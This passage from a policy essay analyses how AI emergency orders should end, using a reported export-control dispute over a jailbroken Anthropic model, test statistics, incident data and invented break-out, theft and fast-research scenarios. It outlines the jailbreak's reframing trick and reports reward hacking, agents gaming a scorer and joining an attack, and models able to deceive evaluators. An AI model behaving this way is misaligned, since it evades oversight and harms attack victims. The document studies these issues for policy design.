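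*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

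The diversion ground at least implies an exit test, because the order should end once the risk becomes acceptable. But Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic therefore had no written account of what it needed to fix.

### What each side thought was wrong

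The closest thing to a public exit criterion was a post on X by David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI "czar". He wrote on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, the method of getting past Fable's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

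People close to Anthropic gave Axios a different account, saying that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and provided no details of the threat. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company ever refused to fix a problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

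The two sides also disagreed about whether the jailbreak was dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described it as narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read the report on the jailbreak unpaid at Anthropic's request, largely agreed. According to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), Fable had refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". Moussouris thought the model was doing what defenders need it to do.

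Fortune (2026) reported that officials still maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Sacks argued that it was hard to see a way to operate a cyberweapon as anything but serious.

Anthropic was judging the jailbreak by what it had produced so far, and by that standard the order could have ended at once. Officials were judging it by what it might produce, so for them the order could end only when nobody could reach Mythos's abilities through Fable. That might never happen, since Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) notes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can achieve it today.

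Officials may also have had a reason they did not give the company. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did matter, patching Fable would not have resolved it.

### The fix and who approved it

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that blocked requests go to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

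A system that blocks 99 per cent of attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. That would be alarming if a single success produced a working weapon. Anthropic says the few responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

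Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both the old and the new ones were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's opinion does not explain why the order was necessary on 12 June but not on 30 June.

Lutnick's stated reasons, in his letter of 26 June, were that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he added that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments,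 as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the controls.

Anyone with Amazon's report and access to Fable could test whether the patch works, but checking the diversion risk would require seeing Commerce's evaluation. When a company promises to report future misuse, no one can yet test whether it will.

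The Commerce Department issued the order, tested the repair, and lifted the order after deciding that the repair was good enough. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that assessing the model's risks was the job of CAISI, which is also part of Commerce.

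The episode still offers some support for executive discretion. Officials ended the order in 18 days without a legal deadline, well within the 30 days that the ARTICLE ONE Act would allow before a vote in Congress. They also restored access in stages, starting with vetted users. But Anthropic's product had hundreds of millions of users and the company met with the government daily, so a small company with an obscure model might have waited much longer.

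### When companies pause themselves

AI companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. It continued developing Astra but paused internal work that did not meet stronger security controls, and it moved the model into isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access, as Perez recounts.

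Teams could apparently resume paused work once they met those controls. This was a sensible condition, because a company can improve its security much faster than it can prove a model harmless. But meeting the controls would not have shown whether Astra was dangerous. Outsiders would also have needed access to OpenAI's internal systems to check that each team had met them before restarting.

OpenAI's earlier promise to halt development has a looser condition. The halt lasts only until the company has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard. On a literal reading, OpenAI could restart development once it had a good plan, even before anyone had built or tested the safeguards in it.

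OpenAI paused work again in September, and Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and some of its training during the year. Each company decided for itself when to resume.

Some pauses were even harder to check because nobody outside the company knew about them. In August Anthropic disclosed two earlier delays that it had not announced at the time. In February it had rolled back training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. In April it had frozen some of its training environments.

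Amodei has since proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. The evaluators could confirm that a pause had started and that its conditions had been met before it ended. Perez points out that the arrangement would rest on contracts, so an emergency law could not assume that a company would have evaluators or keep them.

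### Why a clean test proves little

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once, but proving that the ability is absent is much harder. Before Fable's release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Amazon reported its narrower jailbreak two days after the release.

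If testers attack a model 300 times and never succeed, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent, because at a rate of 1 per cent they would probably have succeeded at least once. They would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

These figures apply only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. In the Fable case, a tester could have asked for a security review 30,000 times, been refused every time and still missed the request to "fix this code". Varying the attacks helps more than increasing their number, but nobody can list every possible attack.

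Tests become even less reliable if a model can tell them apart from real use. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with an imagined scenario in which a model usually behaves like a helpful assistant, but its evaluators do not believe they could tell if it was lying.

By 2026 there was evidence that AI agents can investigate the tests they are given. In the July test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up without permission, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that examined the incident, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

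This does not show that the agents were hiding abilities from their testers. But it would be unwise to end an emergency based on a score the agents had been trying to influence. Investigators would need to examine what the agents did during the test as well as the result.

A company's first attempt at a repair can also fail. In 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting an unprompted political theme into unrelated answers, and according to Perez's review of the case, the behavior continued after its operators first tried to correct it. In that case, an order that ended as soon as the company announced a fix would have ended too early.

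### Copied weights and a moving frontier

In June Anthropic could make both models unavailable within hours because it controlled access to them. If someone had stolen the weights, switching off Anthropic's service would not have affected their copy. Wasil and colleagues warned in 2024 that such a theft could seriously undermine the government's ability to respond.

Even deletion by a cooperative company is hard to confirm. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. Perez explains that an outsider can't easily do better because a company can copy weights quickly, and further training may make a copy hard to recognise.

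If a model is stolen, the thief is unlikely to sign a sworn statement, so a more realistic test would be whether defences had caught up, for example whether software companies had repaired the vulnerabilities the model could exploit. Outside experts could check those repairs without finding the thief.

Other companies also keep releasing stronger models during an emergency. In mid-June an administration official told Axios that no other model had matched Mythos. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and six weeks later the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A criterion that compared Fable with its rivals could have given a different result in August than in June, even if Fable had not changed.

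Anthropic made a comparison of this kind in its defence, testing eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and finding that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. This is a fair reason to lift an order against one company, because the order no longer keeps the ability away from anyone. But if an emergency ended because every company offered the same dangerous ability, the public would be less safe than when the emergency began.

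An AI law could separate the decision to lift an order against a particular model from the decision to end the emergency. Officials would lift the order once it stopped being useful, but the emergency could continue if the danger had spread. They would then need measures that applied to the whole industry.

### A safety case as the exit test

A safety case could bring this evidence together. The developer would state what it wanted to do, such as restoring public access to a model, then break the claim "this is safe enough" into smaller claims that someone else could check. The emergency order would end for that use when an independent reviewer accepted the argument.

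Anthropic did not present its June announcement as a safety case, but it contained many of the parts.

| Claim needed for Fable's return | Evidence Anthropic gave | What an outside reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The reported jailbreak no longer works | New classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases | Number of attempts, the prompts and the answers that got through |
| Similar jailbreaks do little harm | No universal jailbreak found; classifiers block many borderline requests | New attacks written by people outside the company |
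| The jailbreak gave attackers nothing new | Other models found the same vulnerabilities | A repeat of the comparison on harder targets |
| Anthropic will notice serious misuse | Monitoring, and a round-the-clock team in preparation | A trial in which testers attack without warning |

In the June dispute, this format would have let officials say if they accepted the first claim but doubted the second. Anthropic would then have known that blocking Amazon's exact technique was not enough.

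A safety case can fail by leaving out a threat. If officials' real worry was Chinese access to Mythos, every claim in the table could be true without addressing it. The government would therefore have to list its concerns, in secret if necessary, before the developer wrote the safety case.

The evidence may also come from the system whose safety is in question. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that future AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments while being very capable of deception and "obfuscation of evidence", and it proposes very high evidentiary standards in response. Perez considers this a poor response, and I think he is right, because a higher standard of proof doesn't help a reviewer who can't trust the evidence. The reviewer would need some evidence from outside the system, such as network records kept by another company.

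A case can also go out of date. Anthropic explained in a later post on its safeguards that it can adjust how cautious Fable's classifiers are. When it brought the model back, it promised to refine the classifiers over the following weeks so that they would block fewer harmless requests. That would help programmers, but the safeguards in use by August might not be the ones officials approved on 30 June.

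### What Perez found about stopping and restarting

None of the instruments in Perez's survey specifies who may authorise a system's return to service, or on what evidence. The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing an end state. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a user can halt them "in a safe state", but it does not define that state or give any public authority the power to put a running system into it.

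Perez also studied how AI systems have been stopped in practice. He took 1,400 reported incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified each incident under rules he had written. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. The other 241 had the following causes.

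| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Decision by a company or other private institution | 76 |
| Order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

Perez judged that a stop had been possible but absent in 632 of the 972 incidents. In 506 of those, someone could technically have stopped the system, but nobody had the legal authority to require it. But for systems that act with little supervision, a technical means of stopping them was missing in 30 of 35 cases. A restart rule for AI agents should therefore require proof that someone can stop them again. Officials can test this by ordering a shutdown and checking whether the agents stop.

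The incident figures deserve caution. The two models gave the same answer about 80 per cent of the time on what had stopped a system, but only about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult or high-stakes cases on which the models agreed, and changed five. The split between legal and technical gaps also depends on his decision to count most harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps.

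The database covers only reported incidents, so it may miss a system that a company quietly switches off in time. Perez used a copy from May 2026, which predates the June order and the July attack. He asked what stopped each system and whether a stop was feasible, so his figures can't show how often a system restarted too soon.

Under his proposal for new orders, each order would state the reasons for it, the conditions for restarting, and who may certify that those conditions have been met. It would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act has no comparable rule for restarting.

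### What would make an exit criterion checkable

"Fable is safe" is too broad a claim to test. Lutnick could instead have written that the restriction would end when independent testers, using Amazon's technique and their own variations, obtained a working exploit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. They would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show this with 95 per cent confidence. The 1-in-1,000 threshold is arbitrary, and Congress or the agency would have to defend it. But Anthropic would have known what to build, and a court could have judged whether Commerce was entitled to keep the order in force.

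The order would also have to define a harmful result. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. An agency could adopt a scale like this and set the score below which an order must end. The agency should not leave the scoring to the companies that wrote the scale. It should also record which existing tools it used for comparison, because these change every month.

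The choice of tester matters as much as the test. CAISI has the technical staff, but it answers to the official who signed the June order. Moussouris showed that an outsider can review a confidential report within days, though Anthropic chose her. A law could require a list of qualified testers and have someone other than the company or the department that issued the order choose from it.

The tester would need a legal right of access as well as independence. The EU has a panel of independent scientists who can issue an alert about a dangerous general-purpose model, but only the European Commission can compel a company to give access to the model. Connecticut will let up to five independent organisations assess AI models from 2027 to 2030, but they can't make an unwilling company take part. An emergency law could solve this by requiring a company to give testers access before it restarts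 its model. The law could also take away a government's right to renew the order if it refused to let testers in.

Testers could publish the number of attempts, the success rate and their conclusion but keep the prompts secret, because a working jailbreak is dangerous. Members of Congress and judges could see the full report. If the secretary rejected a favourable result, the law could require the secretary to explain in writing which claim had failed.

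If an AI agent has escaped its controls, it would help to know whether it is still running, whether it can reach the internet and whether officials can shut it down. A jailbreak rate would be of little use. Different companies often control the model, the servers and the tools an agent uses, so investigators could check the developer's account against a cloud provider's records. The provider may have its own interests, as Amazon did in June, so investigators should compare records from more than one company.

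An AI order could also require the same testers to run a second test 30 days after the restart, on the version then in use. If Anthropic had made Fable's classifiers less cautious by then, the testers would find out whether the original jailbreak worked again.

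## Three AI emergencies run under four sets of rules

An emergency can end badly even with a checkable exit criterion if nobody has to act on the criterion or a deadline arrives first. Three invented emergencies, each beginning on Monday 1 March 2027, show how much the ending depends on the other rules.

In the break-out, AI agents attack hospitals and banks, using a model that an American company already sells. Engineers shut down the last agent on 15 March. The company repairs the underlying fault on 20 April, and independent testers confirm the repair on 30 April.

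In the theft, a foreign group steals the weights of a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities and copies them to servers in several countries. Nobody ever recovers every copy. Software companies finish fixing the most serious vulnerabilities on 30 November.

In the fast-research case, an American company has handed most of its AI research to AI systems, and its models are improving several times faster than they were a year earlier. Nothing has gone wrong yet. Wasil and colleagues imagined a similar company in 2024, whose AI sped up research tenfold. The company kept going because it feared that a less cautious competitor would overtake it.

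Suppose the ARTICLE ONE Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are both law as introduced. Each emergency runs separately under four sets of rules: the National Emergencies Act, the ARTICLE ONE Act's 30-day approval rule, an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, and a pause on the company's model that ends only when independent testers certify that the danger named in the order has gone.

Suppose also that Congress has let the president stop a company from running a model during a national emergency. No law gives the president this power today, and the ARTICLE ONE Act would not either, because a vote to approve an emergency under the bill grants no new authority. Without this power, a president would have to rely mainly on IEEPA, which would probably not cover the fast-research case at all.

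Someone also has to declare each emergency, and this example assumes that Trump declares all three. He might well refuse to declare one over fast research. In September 2026 he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

| Rule | Who must act, and when | If nobody acts |
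|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Each house considers a vote by 1 September 2027; president can give notice of continuation from 2 December | Emergency ends on 1 March 2028 |
| 30-day approval | Congress passes a resolution and the president signs it by 31 March 2027 | Emergency ends after 31 March 2027 |
| Kill Switch Act order | Company asks for reconsideration by noon on 3 March and goes to court by 30 April; secretary can lift the order at any time | Order continues |
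| Pause with a stated condition | Testers certify that the danger has gone; no deadline | Pause continues |

The next table gives the likeliest result in each case. Some entries depend on a guess about how Congress would vote.

| Rule | Break-out | Theft | Fast research |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | Can last until 1 March 2028, almost a year after containment | Lasts until 1 March 2028, and longer if the president renews it | Can last until 1 March 2028, and longer if the president renews it |
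| 30-day approval | Lapses after 31 March 2027, before the repair | Congress approves it until 1 March 2028 | Lapses after 31 March 2027, while research is still speeding up |
| Kill Switch Act order | Starts on 1 March 2027 and has no end date | No order, because theft is not a covered incident | No order, because there has been no incident |
| Pause with a stated condition | Ends on 30 April 2027 | Never ends, because nobody can confirm that every copy has gone | Still in force on 1 March 2028, because nobody has an accepted test |

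### Why some of these results are surprising

The 30-day rule ends the break-out emergency first, but probably too early. By late March the attacks have stopped, and many members of Congress would see little reason to renew. Congress usually takes a recess around Easter, which falls on 28 March in 2027, so members might have to vote a week early. If they don't renew, the company can restart its agents on 1 April with the fault still in them. The pause ends a month later, but by then testers have confirmed the repair.

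The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, applies to only one of the three cases. Its definition of a covered incident includes a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but not a person stealing them. The bill requires the secretary of homeland security to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, but not the definition of an incident, so the secretary could not easily close this gap.

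If the stolen model later caused $100 million in damage, that might count as an incident. But the secretary could send orders only to companies the bill covers, and here that would probably be the company the model was stolen from. Perez would let officials give emergency orders to companies that supply computing power. Those companies could cut off any servers the thieves rented, but not computers the thieves owned.

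The bill seems to leave out fast research on purpose. Representatives Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, and Ted Lieu both said in October 2026 that slowing AI development was not an option, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu also said that people must be able to turn a system off "if it's got capabilities you did not expect". But his bill would let the secretary act if a system hid a capability from its monitors, not if it openly showed a frightening new one.

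An exit condition works badly in the theft case because the order names a danger that nobody can remove. The company's model stays off for ever while the thieves keep using their copy. This could help the thieves, since defenders might have been using the model to find and repair vulnerabilities. Tying the condition to software repairs would avoid this.

The 1976 rules work surprisingly well in the fast-research emergency. If the president takes the danger seriously, the pause can last a year without a vote in a sceptical Congress. But it depends entirely on the president, who could also lift it the next day.

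### The first deadline and each renewal

The lapse on 31 March suggests a slightly longer first period.

> The emergency ends 45 days after the president declares it, unless Congress votes to renew it.

This would move the first deadline to 15 April, but a president could misuse the powers for two more weeks without a vote. Supporters of executive discretion would reject any fixed deadline because an adversary could wait for it. Some supporters of automatic expiry would find even 30 days too long.

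Congress also has to decide how hard renewal should be.

> Congress may renew the emergency for up to 90 days at a time, by a recorded majority vote in each house. The president must sign each renewal.

Ackerman wanted each renewal to require a larger majority than the last, because a simple majority may renew an emergency out of habit. His rule would suit the break-out, where the danger fades, but not the theft, where renewal would require 80 per cent of the vote by 8 September, nearly three months before the software repairs are complete. Supporters of executive discretion would reject both rules, since either could end an emergency that the president still thought necessary.

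Members need something to base these votes on.

> Before each vote, the president must give Congress test results or incident records from the previous 30 days. Technical experts independent of the government and the company must report on this evidence.

The ARTICLE ONE Act requires the president to submit a report estimating how long an emergency will last or stating that no reasonable estimate is possible. The president must send it to party leaders and two committees, including the House transportation committee. An AI law should probably add the committees that handle technology and intelligence.

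Supporters of executive discretion would object that the evidence may be secret and that preparing it takes staff away from the crisis. Both are real problems, although the experts could brief members in private. A company might also refuse to hand over its records, hoping the emergency would lapse. The law could extend the order until the company complied.

A president who lost the vote could try to declare the same emergency again.

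If Congress refuses to renew an emergency, the president may not declare another over the same danger for one year, unless new evidence shows that the danger has grown. Ending an emergency early does not trigger this rule.

If the emergency in the fast-research case lapsed, the ARTICLE ONE Act would stop Trump from declaring another over the same circumstances until his term ends in January 2029. That is a long time if models are improving several times faster than before. The exception for new evidence solves this problem but creates a loophole, because almost every new model produces new evidence. Strict supporters of automatic expiry would reject the exception, and supporters of executive discretion would reject the ban.

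### Ending different measures at different times

A shutdown can harm people who depend on a model, while a ban on publishing its weights usually harms far fewer.

An order that shuts down a model used by hospitals or other essential services ends after 14 days, unless officials issue a new one with written reasons. A ban on publishing a model's weights lasts as long as the emergency.

Under a 14-day limit, the first shutdown order in the break-out would end on 15 March, the day engineers stopped the last agent. Officials could renew it because the fault remained, but they would have to state that reason. This would add paperwork during a crisis and give hospitals more dates to track. People who want an emergency to end when stated conditions are met would reject the limit, since a faulty model is no safer after 14 days.

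People also need time to adjust when the emergency itself ends.

> Officials must give 14 days' notice before ending any support that people depend on. If the emergency ends sooner, that support continues for 14 days, but officials may not issue new orders.

By contrast, the ARTICLE ONE Act would terminate contracts made under emergency powers on the day the emergency ends, and return money that officials had not yet committed. Security companies still repairing hospital networks after the break-out could lose their contracts on the night of 31 March.

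Supporters of automatic expiry would dislike paying for emergency measures after Congress had refused to renew them. But if the government had to pay hospitals for each day of a shutdown, officials would have a reason to end it sooner. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a model law in 2024 that would compensate innocent parties in an AI emergency.

A model can also return for some uses before others.

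> When independent testers accept that a model is safe for a particular use, officials must allow that use within three days.

After the break-out, hospitals might get back a tool that summarizes records in early April, while agents with internet access stay off until 30 April. The AI Kill Switch Act lists similar steps for withdrawing a system, such as slowing it down, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. Officials could reverse these steps to restore a system, but the bill does not require them to.

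Staged restoration needs more testing, and someone has to check that users stay within the permitted use. Some supporters of stated conditions would reject staged restoration because every use may rely on the same dangerous model. The Fable jailbreak shows why they might worry, since it raised the question of whether users could reach Mythos's abilities through the public version.

### Keeping the evidence and reviewing the decision

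An order to shut down quickly can destroy the evidence that testers need later. Perez warns that cutting the power may corrupt the logs showing what an agent did.

> The company must keep the model's weights, activity logs and test records securely for two years after the order ends.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to preserve weights and operating records, but it does not specify for how long or how securely. Keeping them is risky because thieves could steal the weights and the logs may contain private conversations. Requiring companies to keep them for two years after the emergency would give investigators time to examine the logs before they are deleted, though strict supporters of automatic expiry might object to an emergency duty that lasts that long.

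> An independent inquiry must publish a report within six months after the emergency ends, or one year after the emergency began if it is still in force. The report must cover whether the emergency was necessary and whether it ended at the right time.

Without the one-year limit, a government could avoid the inquiry by never ending the emergency. The Republican ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of major incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board would be a useful start, but it would need a majority vote to open each investigation. It would also be part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would help carry out Kill Switch orders.

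The inquiry would take officials' and engineers' time. Supporters of executive discretion might also reject it because officials who fear criticism in hindsight could hesitate to act in the next crisis.

### A date and a condition together

The best parts of automatic expiry and stated conditions can fit into one rule.

The president may declare an AI emergency for 45 days and must publish, within seven days, the condition that will end it. The emergency ends on the 45th day unless Congress renews it for up to 90 days. Congress may change the condition when it renews. The emergency ends sooner if independent testers certify that the condition has been met. Anyone under an order may ask the testers for a decision, and they must answer within 14 days.

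The 45-day and 90-day periods come from the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill on frontier AI. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model for 45 days after a preliminary determination that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, but could be renewed. The combined rule keeps these periods but requires Congress to vote.

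| Case | Published condition | Congress must renew by | Emergency ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-out | Company has repaired the fault and shown that it can stop the agents | 15 April | 30 April 2027 |
| Theft | Software companies have repaired the listed vulnerabilities | 15 April, 14 July and 12 October | 30 November 2027 |
| Fast research | Company has shown that it can control the systems doing its research | 15 April, but Congress does not | 15 April 2027 |

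In the break-out, Congress would have to renew the emergency five days before the company repaired the fault. This should be easier to win than the vote under the 30-day rule, because members would have a published list of what the company still had to do. The condition would then end the emergency 75 days before the next deadline.

The theft would be less fully resolved, because the thieves would still have the model in December and might use it to find new vulnerabilities. But the company and its customers would no longer be under emergency orders, and the government could keep sanctions on the thieves.

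The testers might also miss their 14-day deadline. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act has a similar problem with reviews of new models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the government would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that a company could deploy its model if officials didn't finish in time. That default puts pressure on the government, but it would be risky after an attack. It would be safer then to keep the order in force and let a court compel the testers to answer. If that failed, the company would still have the next vote in Congress.

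The combined rule fails on fast research. By 15 April nobody has been hurt, most of the evidence is in one company's records, and the company says a pause would help China. Guthrie asked in October, "what's the immediate threat?", and many members of Congress would ask the same. If they let the emergency lapse, the company could resume its research on 16 April with more capable systems than it had in March.

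Renewal would not solve the problem either. There is no accepted test yet of whether a company can control AI systems that do most of its research, so the testers could not certify that the condition had been met. Congress would face the same vote in July, October and January, with little new evidence each time. Eventually it would either stop renewing the emergency or keep treating a permanent problem as one.

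Orders under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, could apply to this case, because they cover a company's internal use of a model and don't require an incident. *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". But the commerce secretary would have to show that fast research met this definition, and the bill would leave that decision to the secretary, whose president might not want to slow AI down.

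The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would set permanent safety standards and let the government use emergency powers only when those standards could not handle a threat. Under such a system, officials could have examined the company's automated research well before March 2027. Before anyone declared an emergency, Congress would still have to decide in ordinary law how much automation was too much.
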